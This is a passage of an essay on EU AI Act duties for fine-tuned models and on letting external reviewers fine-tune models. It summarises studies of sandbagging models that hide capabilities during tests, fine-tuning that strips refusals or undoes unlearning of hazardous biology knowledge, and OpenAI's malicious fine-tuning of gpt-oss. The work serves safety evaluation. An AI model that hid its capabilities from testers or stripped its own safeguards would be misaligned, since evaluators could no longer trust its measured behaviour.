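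The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office expects to rely first on technical discussions with companies.

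### One case below the threshold and one above

For many language models, training compute is roughly

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. One of the European Commission's sample models has 1.54 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens:

$$C_{\text{orig}} \approx 6 \times (1.54 \times 10^{9}) \times (18 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.66 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

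The threshold for modifying it is a third of that, about $5.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

If the hospital fine-tunes this model on 10,000 discharge summaries of 2,000 tokens each, including the notes, and makes three passes through them, it trains on 60 million tokens. This takes about $5.5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, which is 100,000 times below the threshold, so the hospital does not become a provider of the model.

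If a translation company continues training the same model on 8 trillion tokens of text in other languages, it uses about $7.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 44% of the original compute, so it becomes a provider. The number of parameters cancels out when all of them are trained, so a modifier becomes a provider, roughly, if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer.

A modifier may be unable to find out or estimate the original compute. In that case, the European Commission substitutes a fixed threshold:

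- a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP, about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, if the original model has systemic risk;
- a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP, about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$, for other general-purpose models.

The hospital stays far below both thresholds. But if the translation company had used only 5 trillion tokens, or $4.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, it would be below the relative threshold and above the fixed one, so it would count as a provider only if it could not find out how much compute the developer had used. The gap between the thresholds is larger for frontier models. If a developer used $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train a model, the relative threshold would be $10^{26}$ FLOP, 30 times the fixed one. Modifiers who plan large training runs therefore have good reason to ask developers how much compute they used.

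### Fine-tuning that creates a high-risk system

The hospital can also become a provider under the Act's separate rules for AI systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that whoever modifies a system may become its new provider if the result is a high-risk system. This rule does not depend on how much compute the modification uses. A tool that only summarizes a doctor's notes may fall outside the high-risk category, but if the hospital fine-tunes it to recommend treatments, the tool could become a medical device and a high-risk system.

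Hacker and Holweg point out that a deployer can become a provider without training anything. In their example, a personnel department that screens a few job candidates with ChatGPT becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the system's purpose.

The boundary between a model and a system is unclear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that gaps in the definitions make it uncertain who has a provider's duties when several companies supply the parts. If a contractor fine-tunes the model and a hospital adds a filter and a patient database, the two should agree in writing on who is responsible for each part.

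The Commission's guidelines do not cover liability, including compensation for injured patients. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes a "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and can be liable for defects.

### Changes in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *EU AI Act News* (2026), mentions no change to the rule on modified models, although its list of changes is not exhaustive. The European Commission's official Q&A, as of April 2026, repeats the one-third criterion and the two fallbacks. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 2026, but the contents it describes match the July 2025 text.

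The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to safety components of products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The rules cover systems already in service on those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital that retrains an older high-risk system could therefore bring it under the rules.

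The compute thresholds may still change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of them among the Commission's priorities, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. If the Commission raised the $10^{25}$ threshold for systemic risk, the fallback threshold for those who modify such models would presumably rise too.

### Does compute track risk?

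The one-third threshold is far above the amount of training that can remove a model's refusals. Guo and colleagues badly weakened the refusals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 100 harmless examples. If each example had 200 tokens, five passes over the examples came to 100,000 tokens. Meta pretrained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the threshold would be about 5 trillion, or 50 million times as many.

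Defences built to resist fine-tuning also fail well below the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models with fine-tuning data equal to about 0.06% of the pretraining tokens, and a modifier could use 500 times as much without becoming a provider. The translation company, however, could exceed the threshold without making its model more dangerous.

The European Commission justifies the threshold by saying it expects modifications that use this much compute to change a model significantly. That is reasonable, but smaller modifications may also change a model significantly. The Commission also argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change systemic risk, which suggests that the provider should anticipate the effects of smaller ones. However, only providers of models with systemic risk must assess that risk throughout the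 model's lifecycle.

Hacker and Holweg illustrate the gap with the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. A chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system, so the rules for those systems would not apply. If the organisation is not a provider of the model either, no one has to evaluate the new version. They conclude that some fine-tuning must make the modifier a provider. However, a hate-speech dataset would almost certainly be too small to meet the one-third criterion.

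The guidelines allow for exceptions, because the criterion is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. The European Commission could argue that a small training run significantly changed a model's systemic risk. But its *General FAQ* presents the criterion more like a fixed rule, under which modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that relied on this wording would have grounds to complain if the Commission applied a different test.

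### A simple threshold or a test of behaviour

With a compute threshold, companies can tell before they start training whether they will take on a provider's duties. They can estimate compute from the hardware they plan to use or from the sizes of the model and dataset, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. Nearly all the models that customers have trained through OpenAI's service would be far below the threshold. Full provider duties for each one would burden small firms and produce more documents than regulators could read.

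A rule based on behaviour would be much less predictable. A company would have to train and test its model to learn whether the rule applied, and the result could depend on the choice of test questions, as it did in Domingues and colleagues' experiments. A regulator would have to specify the tests, update them and prevent companies from training their models to pass them.

The argument for testing behaviour is that the law is meant to reduce harm, and compute is a poor guide to harm in small training runs. Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", which checks whether the modification introduces or amplifies a risk. They accept compute as a crude but useful proxy, and want duties to increase with the extent of the modification and the likely harm.

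*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers placing more duties on the original developer. A law could require developers to prevent fine-tuning that degrades safeguards, or to refuse access to customers who have broken the rules before. A company that hosts its model could do this, but a developer that has released the weights cannot revoke access to them.

A compute threshold seems adequate for deciding who must write documentation, since large training runs generally use a lot of new data. It is much weaker for deciding who must test for safety. Requiring anyone who offers a fine-tuned model to the public to run a short set of tests before and after fine-tuning would cover more of the risk, and would cost far less than meeting a provider's full duties.

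### Fine-tuning compute in US law

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) found that the United States' Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations without specifying whether fine-tuning counted. California's 2025 frontier-AI law, SB 53, uses the same number but counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. A developer that used $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations for pretraining and $3 \times 10^{25}$ for later training would therefore exceed the threshold.

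The California law has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule. It defines a frontier developer by the compute the developer itself has used or intends to use. A hospital that fine-tunes another company's frontier model therefore does not appear to become a frontier developer. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law more closely, probably has the same result.

### What licences and terms of use require

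*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), from the law firm Orrick, observes that the AI Act does not settle who is responsible for compliance after a model is modified, and suggests ways to handle this in contracts. Standard licences mostly restrict what people may do with a model and do little to divide responsibility for testing it.

Meta's Llama licence incorporates a policy that forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine, and anyone who distributes a fine-tuned version must put "Llama" at the start of its name. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, offers no warranty and requires people who distribute changed files to mark them as changed. Neither licence requires a safety test after fine-tuning, although Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1 advises developers to run tests suited to their application before they deploy it.

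European law also influences licence terms. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk can avoid some documentation duties, but only if anyone may use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission allows proportionate safety restrictions, but a licence cannot require companies with many users to obtain a separate one. Meta's licence requires a separate agreement above 700 million monthly users, so it would probably not qualify for the exemption.

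A provider can also shift responsibility by stating what its product is for. Under draft guidelines that Mayer Brown describes, a system offered for broad use counts as high-risk if its provider does not exclude high-risk uses. OpenAI's notice that it does not intend its services for personalised diagnosis may therefore have legal effect in Europe. If a hospital used the service for diagnosis anyway, the hospital, rather than OpenAI, might have changed its purpose.

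### What the hospital should test again

Hacker and Holweg recommend that the developer test the original model with standard benchmarks and the customiser test the adapted model in the setting where people will use it. For the hospital, the fine-tuning experiments suggest at least the following comparisons between the two models.

| Test | What to compare | Why fine-tuning could change it |
|---|---|---|
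| Harmful requests on many subjects | Share answered | Refusals weaken more on some subjects than others |
| Legitimate questions about overdoses and poisons | Share refused | Safety examples can make a model refuse too much |
| Open-ended questions written like discharge notes | Share of harmful answers | Misalignment may appear only in prompts that resemble the training data |
| Requests for details about patients in the training data | Share of details revealed | The model may have memorised records |
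| Notes that differ only in a patient's sex or ethnicity | Differences in recommended care | Past notes may reflect unequal treatment |
| New notes, with doctors checking the summaries | Omissions and invented facts | Training may have taught errors from old summaries |

The hospital should use the same prompts and settings for both models, and enough prompts to distinguish a real change from chance. If the original model answers 3 of 300 harmful requests and the fine-tuned model answers 12, the difference is probably real. An increase from 1 to 2 out of 50 could easily be due to chance.

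The hospital also has to decide which failures matter most. Hacker and Holweg suggest Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an engineering method that rates each possible failure by its severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect. Engineers often multiply the three scores. On scales of 1 to 10, a missing allergy might score 9 for severity, 2 for frequency and 8 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 144. Clumsy wording might score 2, 7 and 2, which multiply to 28. The hospital should therefore spend more of its doctors' time checking for missing allergies, even though clumsy wording is more common.

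The tests should cover the final model with the hospital's filters on. If the hospital holds the weights, it should also run the tests with the filters off, to see how much the results depend on them. It should repeat the tests whenever it retrains the model or moves to a new base model.

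## Why external reviewers ask to fine-tune models

An external reviewer who examines a foundation model before release has to consider every version that other people might make by fine-tuning it, including people who want to cause harm, whereas a hospital that tests its own fine-tuned model learns about only one version.

The harmful behaviours that a model could show under realistic prompts, tools and modifications make up its risk space. Let $h(m,t,p)$ be the harm that results when someone makes modification $m$, gives the model tools $t$ and sends it prompt $p$. The worst case is

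$$h_{\max} = \max_{m\in M,\ t\in T,\ p\in P} h(m,t,p)$$

where $M$, $T$ and $P$ contain the modifications, tools and prompts that real users could manage. $M$ also contains the option of changing nothing. A reviewer who can only query the model tries some of the prompts and none of the modifications, so the worst result that the reviewer finds is a lower bound on $h_{\max}$ and may be far below it.

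Some of the risk space consists of dormant capabilities, which the model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses an informal definition in which a model "exhibits" a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and "possesses" it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but could not include a French-English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the ability. This definition of possession leaves out abilities that only fine-tuning can bring out, so a model's risk space can include more than the capabilities it "possesses".

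### The argument for access

The case for letting reviewers fine-tune has four premises:

1. Some users can modify the model or reach its dormant capabilities in another way.
2. Tests that rely on prompts can miss those capabilities.
3. Fine-tuning finds some of the capabilities that prompting misses.
4. Independent reviewers catch errors that developers miss.

If all four are true, a review without fine-tuning could pass a model that some of its users can make dangerous. Casper and colleagues presented much of this argument in 2024. They argued that developers try to train away the harmful abilities that models pick up from internet text, but that these abilities can resurface through jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) or a little further training. They also warned that a weak audit can do harm by giving regulators and the public unwarranted confidence in the model.

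### Which users can reach a dormant capability?

Casper and colleagues list three ways in which a model becomes open to modification: a leak (the image generator Stable Diffusion), an open release (Llama 2) and a paid fine-tuning service (GPT-3.5). Open-weight models can plainly be modified, and thousands of "uncensored" versions are already in circulation.

This argument is weaker for closed models that customers cannot fine-tune, such as the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2025. Someone who wants to bring out a dormant capability in such a model has to steal the weights or find a prompt that works. Experiments on model tampering suggest that fine-tuning can still help reviewers predict which prompts will eventually work.

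### Experiments with hidden capabilities

Testers cannot try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different strings of 20 tokens. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a case in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester who used only that introduction would have underrated those models. Researchers know of few natural cases like this, so they have studied the problem by deliberately hiding capabilities in models.

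Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. In the programming task, for instance, a DeepSeek model wrote code about as badly as Pythia-1B without the password and much better with it. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning, without the password. They could measure how much of the ability each method recovered by comparing the results with the model's performance when given the password.

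Fine-tuning on a single good worked solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. The multiple-choice test MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information. Training on problems from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

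Poor demonstrations worked much less well. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own performance with the password. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming ability without any demonstrations. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B so faithfully that it rarely produced a correct answer for the grader to reward.

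*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether one team could detect sandbagging in models prepared by another. A model sandbags when it conceals its capabilities during a test. The first team prepared five models and trained two of them, both versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to underperform on some tests. The second team had to work out which models were sandbagging. A model counted as a sandbagger if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when given its password.

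In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours to prompt the models and examine their activations, but could not train them. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three benign models as sandbaggers.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on up to 16 correct answers from Claude Opus 4.1. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the relevant test restored full performance in both sandbagging models, and the team identified the one it had missed earlier. But the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. The same training sometimes raised the scores of benign models, so the team could not conclude from a higher score that a model had been sandbagging.

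For a reviewer who wants to know what a model can do, Taylor and colleagues' result is more encouraging than the team's record suggests, because the reviewer needs the model's full score and doesn't have to establish why it scored lower before.

### Recovering knowledge after unlearning

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied attempts to remove a capability from a model instead of hiding it. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, targeting its knowledge of biology that could help someone cause harm. They then attacked the resulting models in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed the model's weights or activations.

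The table shows the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the original model and five of the unlearned models answered correctly. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
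| Representation Noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation Rerouting had lowered the model's score by 44 percentage points. The best prompt attack recovered 2 of those points, and the best tampering attack recovered 40. A reviewer limited to prompts would have concluded that the unlearning had worked. Two of the five prompt attacks also used the model's gradients, which a black-box reviewer would not have. TAR seems to resist tampering, but the TAR model scored only 0.12 on a conversation test, compared with 0.78 for the original model, and its writing often lacked fluency.

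Fine-tuning was especially effective, and 16 training steps were enough to undo the best unlearning methods. Che and colleagues also found that models that were easier to tamper with tended to be easier to attack with prompts, and that fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best prompt attack did. Fine-tuning may therefore help reviewers assess closed models, because if it cannot bring out a capability, a future jailbreak probably won't either. However, this pattern comes from one small base model and one subject, and fine-tuning can greatly overestimate what prompt attacks would recover, as it would for Representation Rerouting.

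These experiments support the claim that fine-tuning finds some capabilities that prompting misses. They are less informative about how often this happens in models that nobody has deliberately altered. The largest model tested has 70 billion parameters and is well behind current frontier systems.

### What independent reviewers add

A developer could accept all of this and do the fine-tuning itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before release. The argument for external access therefore also needs evidence that outsiders find things developers miss.

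There is some evidence that developers' own tests can miss dangers that fine-tuning would reveal. Che and colleagues point out that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering, although anyone could fine-tune those models after release. Greenblatt and colleagues criticise a test in which Anthropic tried to bring out dangerous capabilities in Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Their own results with Llama 7B suggest that demonstrations from a weaker model can leave much of an ability hidden. Independent researchers have also broken defences in tamper-resistant models that looked strong in their inventors' tests.

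Casper and colleagues note that a thorough audit can expose a developer to embarrassment and perhaps legal liability, which also gives the developer a reason not to look too hard. But this premise is the least tested of the four, and no experiment has given internal and external teams the same model and compared what they found. Independence also doesn't make a reviewer competent, as the mistakes in the auditing game show.

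For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) classified 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers to learn what access outside researchers need. Of the 19 papers on alignment (making models behave as users want), almost three quarters involved fine-tuning a model. All 19 used open models or models built by the researchers' own organisation, and none used a company's programming interface. Seven interviewees, all based at universities, said that limited access had determined which projects they took on.

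The need for fine-tuning was less clear for evaluations of what a model can do. In most of the evaluation papers that Bucknall and Trager collected, researchers only queried the model, and one interviewee said researchers could still do plenty of easy work that way. Other interviewees wanted to fine-tune because some capabilities appear only afterwards. Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers offer trusted researchers at least supervised fine-tuning. They collected the papers in April 2023, before the experiments on password-locked models and sandbagging. Those experiments support fine-tuning in evaluations more strongly than the interviews did.

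### Does fine-tuning reveal a skill or teach it?

The main objection to this kind of test is that fine-tuning may give the model a new ability. If a reviewer trains a model on a thousand worked solutions and it then solves similar problems, the reviewer may have measured the value of the training data. The developer could fairly reply that the released model can't solve these problems.

Whether a skill taught through fine-tuning counts as one of a model's risks depends on who else can fine-tune the model. If anyone can download the weights and obtain similar data, a skill that is easy to teach counts just as a dormant one does. The reviewer should then ask whether attackers could get the data and whether they could teach the same skill to a model that is already public. If the model is closed and nobody else can fine-tune it, a skill that the reviewer taught it is not one of its risks, and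 reporting it as a danger would be wrong.

Several controls help to distinguish what the model had already learned from what fine-tuning taught it. The simplest is to use very little training data. One programming solution cannot teach a model to program, so a large improvement on hundreds of other problems must draw on something the model had already learned. The test problems should also require facts that are not in the training examples. The unlearning experiments control for this less well, because some of the fine-tuning attacks used biology papers that could have taught the model relevant facts.

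The speed of learning is suggestive but doesn't settle the question. Sixteen steps is very little training, but Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models also learned to predict medical text quickly.

A reviewer can also train a copy of the model on poor answers in the same format to see how much of the gain comes from the format or from training itself. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on the weak model's answers, correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The rise was small compared with the effect of good demonstrations, so it explains only a little of their main result.

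The most useful control is a comparison model that resembles the tested model but probably lacks the ability. The reviewer gives both models the same training. If their scores before and after are $T_0$, $T_1$ for the tested model and $C_0$, $C_1$ for the comparison model, the extra gain is

$$D = (T_1 - T_0) - (C_1 - C_0)$$

The comparison model's gain estimates what the training data and format contribute. What remains is evidence of a dormant capability.

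### An invented example

Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a model can find security flaws in unfamiliar software. The reviewer has 200 test problems and trains two separate copies of each model, one on 8 worked solutions and the other on 5,000. The training examples and test problems come from different programs. All the numbers here are invented.

| Training | Tested model | Comparison model | Extra gain $D$ |
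|---|---|---|---|
| 8 solutions | 22% → 64% | 20% → 27% | 42 − 7 = 35 points |
| 5,000 solutions | 22% → 70% | 20% → 62% | 48 − 42 = 6 points |

After training on 8 solutions, the tested model has gained 35 points more than the comparison model. With 200 problems per score, the standard error of this difference, $D$, is about 6 points if the four scores are independent, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain it. If the reviewer also trains a copy of the tested model on 8 poor solutions and it reaches only 25%, the format of the examples explains little of the gain, and the best explanation is that the model already had most of the skill.

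The run with 5,000 solutions mostly shows that this many solutions can teach the skill. The tested model's score of 70% looks more alarming, but the comparison model improves almost as much, and the 6-point difference is no larger than the standard error. If the reviewer had done only this run, and only on the tested model, they would have attributed a 48-point gain to a hidden ability without good reason.

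One weakness of this comparison is that a more capable model may learn faster from the same 8 examples, in which case some of the 35 points reflect quick learning. A good comparison model would therefore match the tested one in size and general ability and differ only in the skill being tested, but outside reviewers rarely have one. Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers give researchers access to "model families", sets of related models that differ in size or in how much fine-tuning they have had. An earlier version from such a family could serve as the comparison.

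### Why a failed attempt does not prove absence

If fine-tuning fails to bring out a capability, the model may lack it, or the reviewer may have used the wrong method. The experiments contain several failures of the second kind, in models that certainly had the ability:

- Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models on tests where those models were not underperforming. This did not restore performance on the tests where they were. Training the models not to refuse did not work either.
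- On a task that involved explaining errors in code, Greenblatt and colleagues' demonstrations never brought the locked model up to its performance with the password, probably because the model could not imitate the explanations well.
- In small models that the same researchers trained from scratch to hide an ability, recovery took two to four times as much data as in models that learned to hide it through later fine-tuning.

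A reviewer can estimate how much a failure should count. Suppose the reviewer's initial probability that the model has the capability is $p$, and that the method would bring out a real capability with probability $d$. If the method never produces a false alarm, the probability that the model has the capability despite the failed attempt is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

If the initial probability is 30% and the method works 80% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to about 8%. If the method works only 40% of the time, a failure lowers it only to about 20%.

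Password-locked models help to estimate $d$, since the researcher knows that the ability is there. But the estimate is probably too high for real cases, because both research teams warn that abilities hidden by a password may be easier to recover than those a model conceals for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues also did not study developers who deliberately make a model hard to fine-tune, or test models with tools and software that lets them act over many steps, which could raise performance further. A reviewer who reports that fine-tuning failed should therefore say what data and methods the attempt used and how well they work on models with a known hidden ability.

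### The case for starting with black-box access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues instead that black-box access is the necessary minimum and that auditors should justify anything more by what they need to test. Stronger access brings auditors closer to being able to reproduce the system, which puts trade secrets and security at greater risk. Black-box tests are also cheaper to run and repeat, and they avoid testing a fine-tuned copy that might never be deployed.

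The paper treats an audit as a hypothesis test. Suppose the law requires $g(f) \le 0$, where $g$ measures how far a model $f$ exceeds some limit. The auditor presumes that the model complies and rejects that presumption only if the evidence against it is strong enough. More access is justified when query results could not provide that evidence.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools, for example, requires a yearly audit of a tool's effects on different groups, such as the rates at which it selects men and women. An auditor can calculate those rates from the tool's outputs, so according to the paper there is no clear need for deeper access.

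The same reasoning supports fine-tuning when the requirement covers modified models. The auditor then has to determine whether $g(m(f)) \le 0$ for every realistic modification $m$, and answers from the unmodified model $f$ are only indirect evidence about $m(f)$. A developer has a reason to grant access if it has to show that the model is safe, but if the auditor must presume safety, the developer gains nothing by granting access that might prove otherwise.

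The two camps are fairly close, and their remaining dispute is mostly about who has to justify the level of access. Casper and colleagues ask for deeper access when an audit calls for more scrutiny, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* accepts that black-box access is not always enough. Bucknall and Trager also want researchers to get only the access that each project needs, and suggest that a board independent of the developer's own research could decide what that is.

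A reviewer can easily justify a request to fine-tune a model that the developer plans to release with open weights, because anyone who downloads it will soon be able to do the same and more. If the model is closed and no customer can fine-tune it, it is reasonable to expect the reviewer to name the capability they want to test, explain why prompts might miss it, and say which result would change the decision to release the model.

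## Adversarial fine-tuning as a worst-case test

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test the worst case through adversarial fine-tuning, which OpenAI calls "malicious fine-tuning". The developer imitates an attacker and trains the model to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) provides a detailed public example. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers trained the model to help with biological and cyber attacks and measured how capable it became. For an open-weight model, it matters little whether such training reveals an existing skill or teaches a new one, as long as real attackers could do the same.

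### How to design the test

The tester has to decide which attacker to imitate, because an attacker's skill, data and budget determine which modifications are realistic. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, distinguishes four kinds of actor, from ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. Skilled attackers are few, but a developer can't ignore them, because ordinary users can download the models they modify.

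The training usually aims to stop the model from refusing and to make it better at the hazardous task. It should also preserve the model's general ability. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the model complies with harmful requests and remains capable, since a model that complies but writes nonsense is of little use to an attacker.

The tester then compares the modified model with a risk threshold and with models that attackers can already download. If $\hat{s}$ is the best score that any of the tester's modified models reaches, $T$ is the threshold and $b$ is the best score of an existing open-weight model, the two quantities of interest are

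$$T - \hat{s} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{s} - b$$

With invented scores of $T = 60$, $\hat{s} = 48$ and $b = 45$, the model scores 12 points below the threshold and would raise the open-weight frontier by 3 points. The developer might release it on that basis. But an attacker may find a better method than the tester did, so the developer should want a comfortable margin.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

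Wallace and colleagues imitated an adversary with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of around seven figures in dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They left out AI self-improvement, a third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and a little more training would not change this.

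The threshold was the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The open-weight comparison models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The closed model was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below High.

A further stage of reinforcement learning easily removed almost all of the model's refusals of unsafe prompts, and the model kept its general ability. Wallace and colleagues then trained one version for biology, with a web browser, and another for cybersecurity. The table compares the biology version with human experts.

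| Biology test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | Below |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in protocols that are not online | 36.4% | Below |

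The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer, so testing only that version would have revealed nothing about its knowledge. After fine-tuning, the model beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge but scored lower on the other three tests.

Training helped much less in cybersecurity. The model's scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which training on hacking puzzles did little to fix.

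An attacker can also retry. Wallace and colleagues modelled the share of puzzles that a model solves within $k$ attempts as

$$1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where $p$ is the success rate of one attempt and $\alpha$ describes how much each retry helps. If $\alpha = 1$, the attempts are independent. If $p$ is 20% and $\alpha$ is 0.5, 16 attempts succeed 59% of the time, compared with 97% for independent attempts. From their own results, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. Someone who searches open-source code for flaws might afford that many, but an intruder who wants to go unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

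The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, but its lead was mostly small. It was about level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on ProtocolQA. It was clearly better than all three competitors only on TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competitors or give them the same tools, so they probably overestimated how much risk gpt-oss would add. Even so, they concluded that the added risk was small.

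According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either domain. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. They also said their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

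### What the outside reviewers did

OpenAI invited three outside reviewers to examine its methods and results: METR, which evaluates frontier models; SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit; and the researcher Daniel Kang. It did not ask outsiders to repeat the training because, as it explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the experiments needed infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have.

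The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and results from o4-mini, an earlier model on which OpenAI had tried the method. They also had a one-hour question session with the researchers. METR (2025) describes the scope as intentionally narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, improved the elicitation or the tests, and took no more than 14 business days to carry out.

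The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. Among other changes, it:

- added training data on debugging laboratory protocols, and created TroubleshootingBench as a test whose answers the model could not have seen online;
- reported refusals separately from failures of ability;
- showed how scores changed with the number of attempts;
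- clarified its assumptions about attackers with few resources;
- tried software in the cyber tests that lets the model choose among several possible next steps.

OpenAI rejected three highly urgent recommendations. It did not use the stronger software in every test, because it expected little gain. It kept ProtocolQA in its risk criteria, although a reviewer wanted it removed because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. It also declined to run a comparison that counted closed models' refusals as failures, because those models rarely refused the harmless questions used in place of dangerous ones.

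OpenAI says it adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR counts 8 in its table. METR considers five of its six urgent items fully addressed. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them.

That omission matters because the decision could have been close. METR notes that o3 had already exceeded expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The reviewers could check whether OpenAI properly measured the skill ProtocolQA tests, but not what score would have led OpenAI to classify the model as High.

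METR also did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, or what an attacker with more resources could do. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result, which would make the improved version available to everyone. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between drafts of the paper, but says its conclusions did not change.

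SecureBio tested an adversarially fine-tuned version itself rather than only reviewing methods, using benchmarks and manual attempts to elicit harmful help. On four of its automated tests, the fine-tuned versions performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. But based on all its tests, SecureBio judged the model less reliable than o3. The tests gave outsiders some direct evidence about the modified model, although OpenAI had chosen how to modify it.

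### Four arrangements and what each can establish

A reviewer does not have to choose between doing all the training and reading a report. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer fine-tunes the model | Whether methods of the reviewer's own choosing bring out a dangerous ability | Whether a richer or more skilled attacker would get further |
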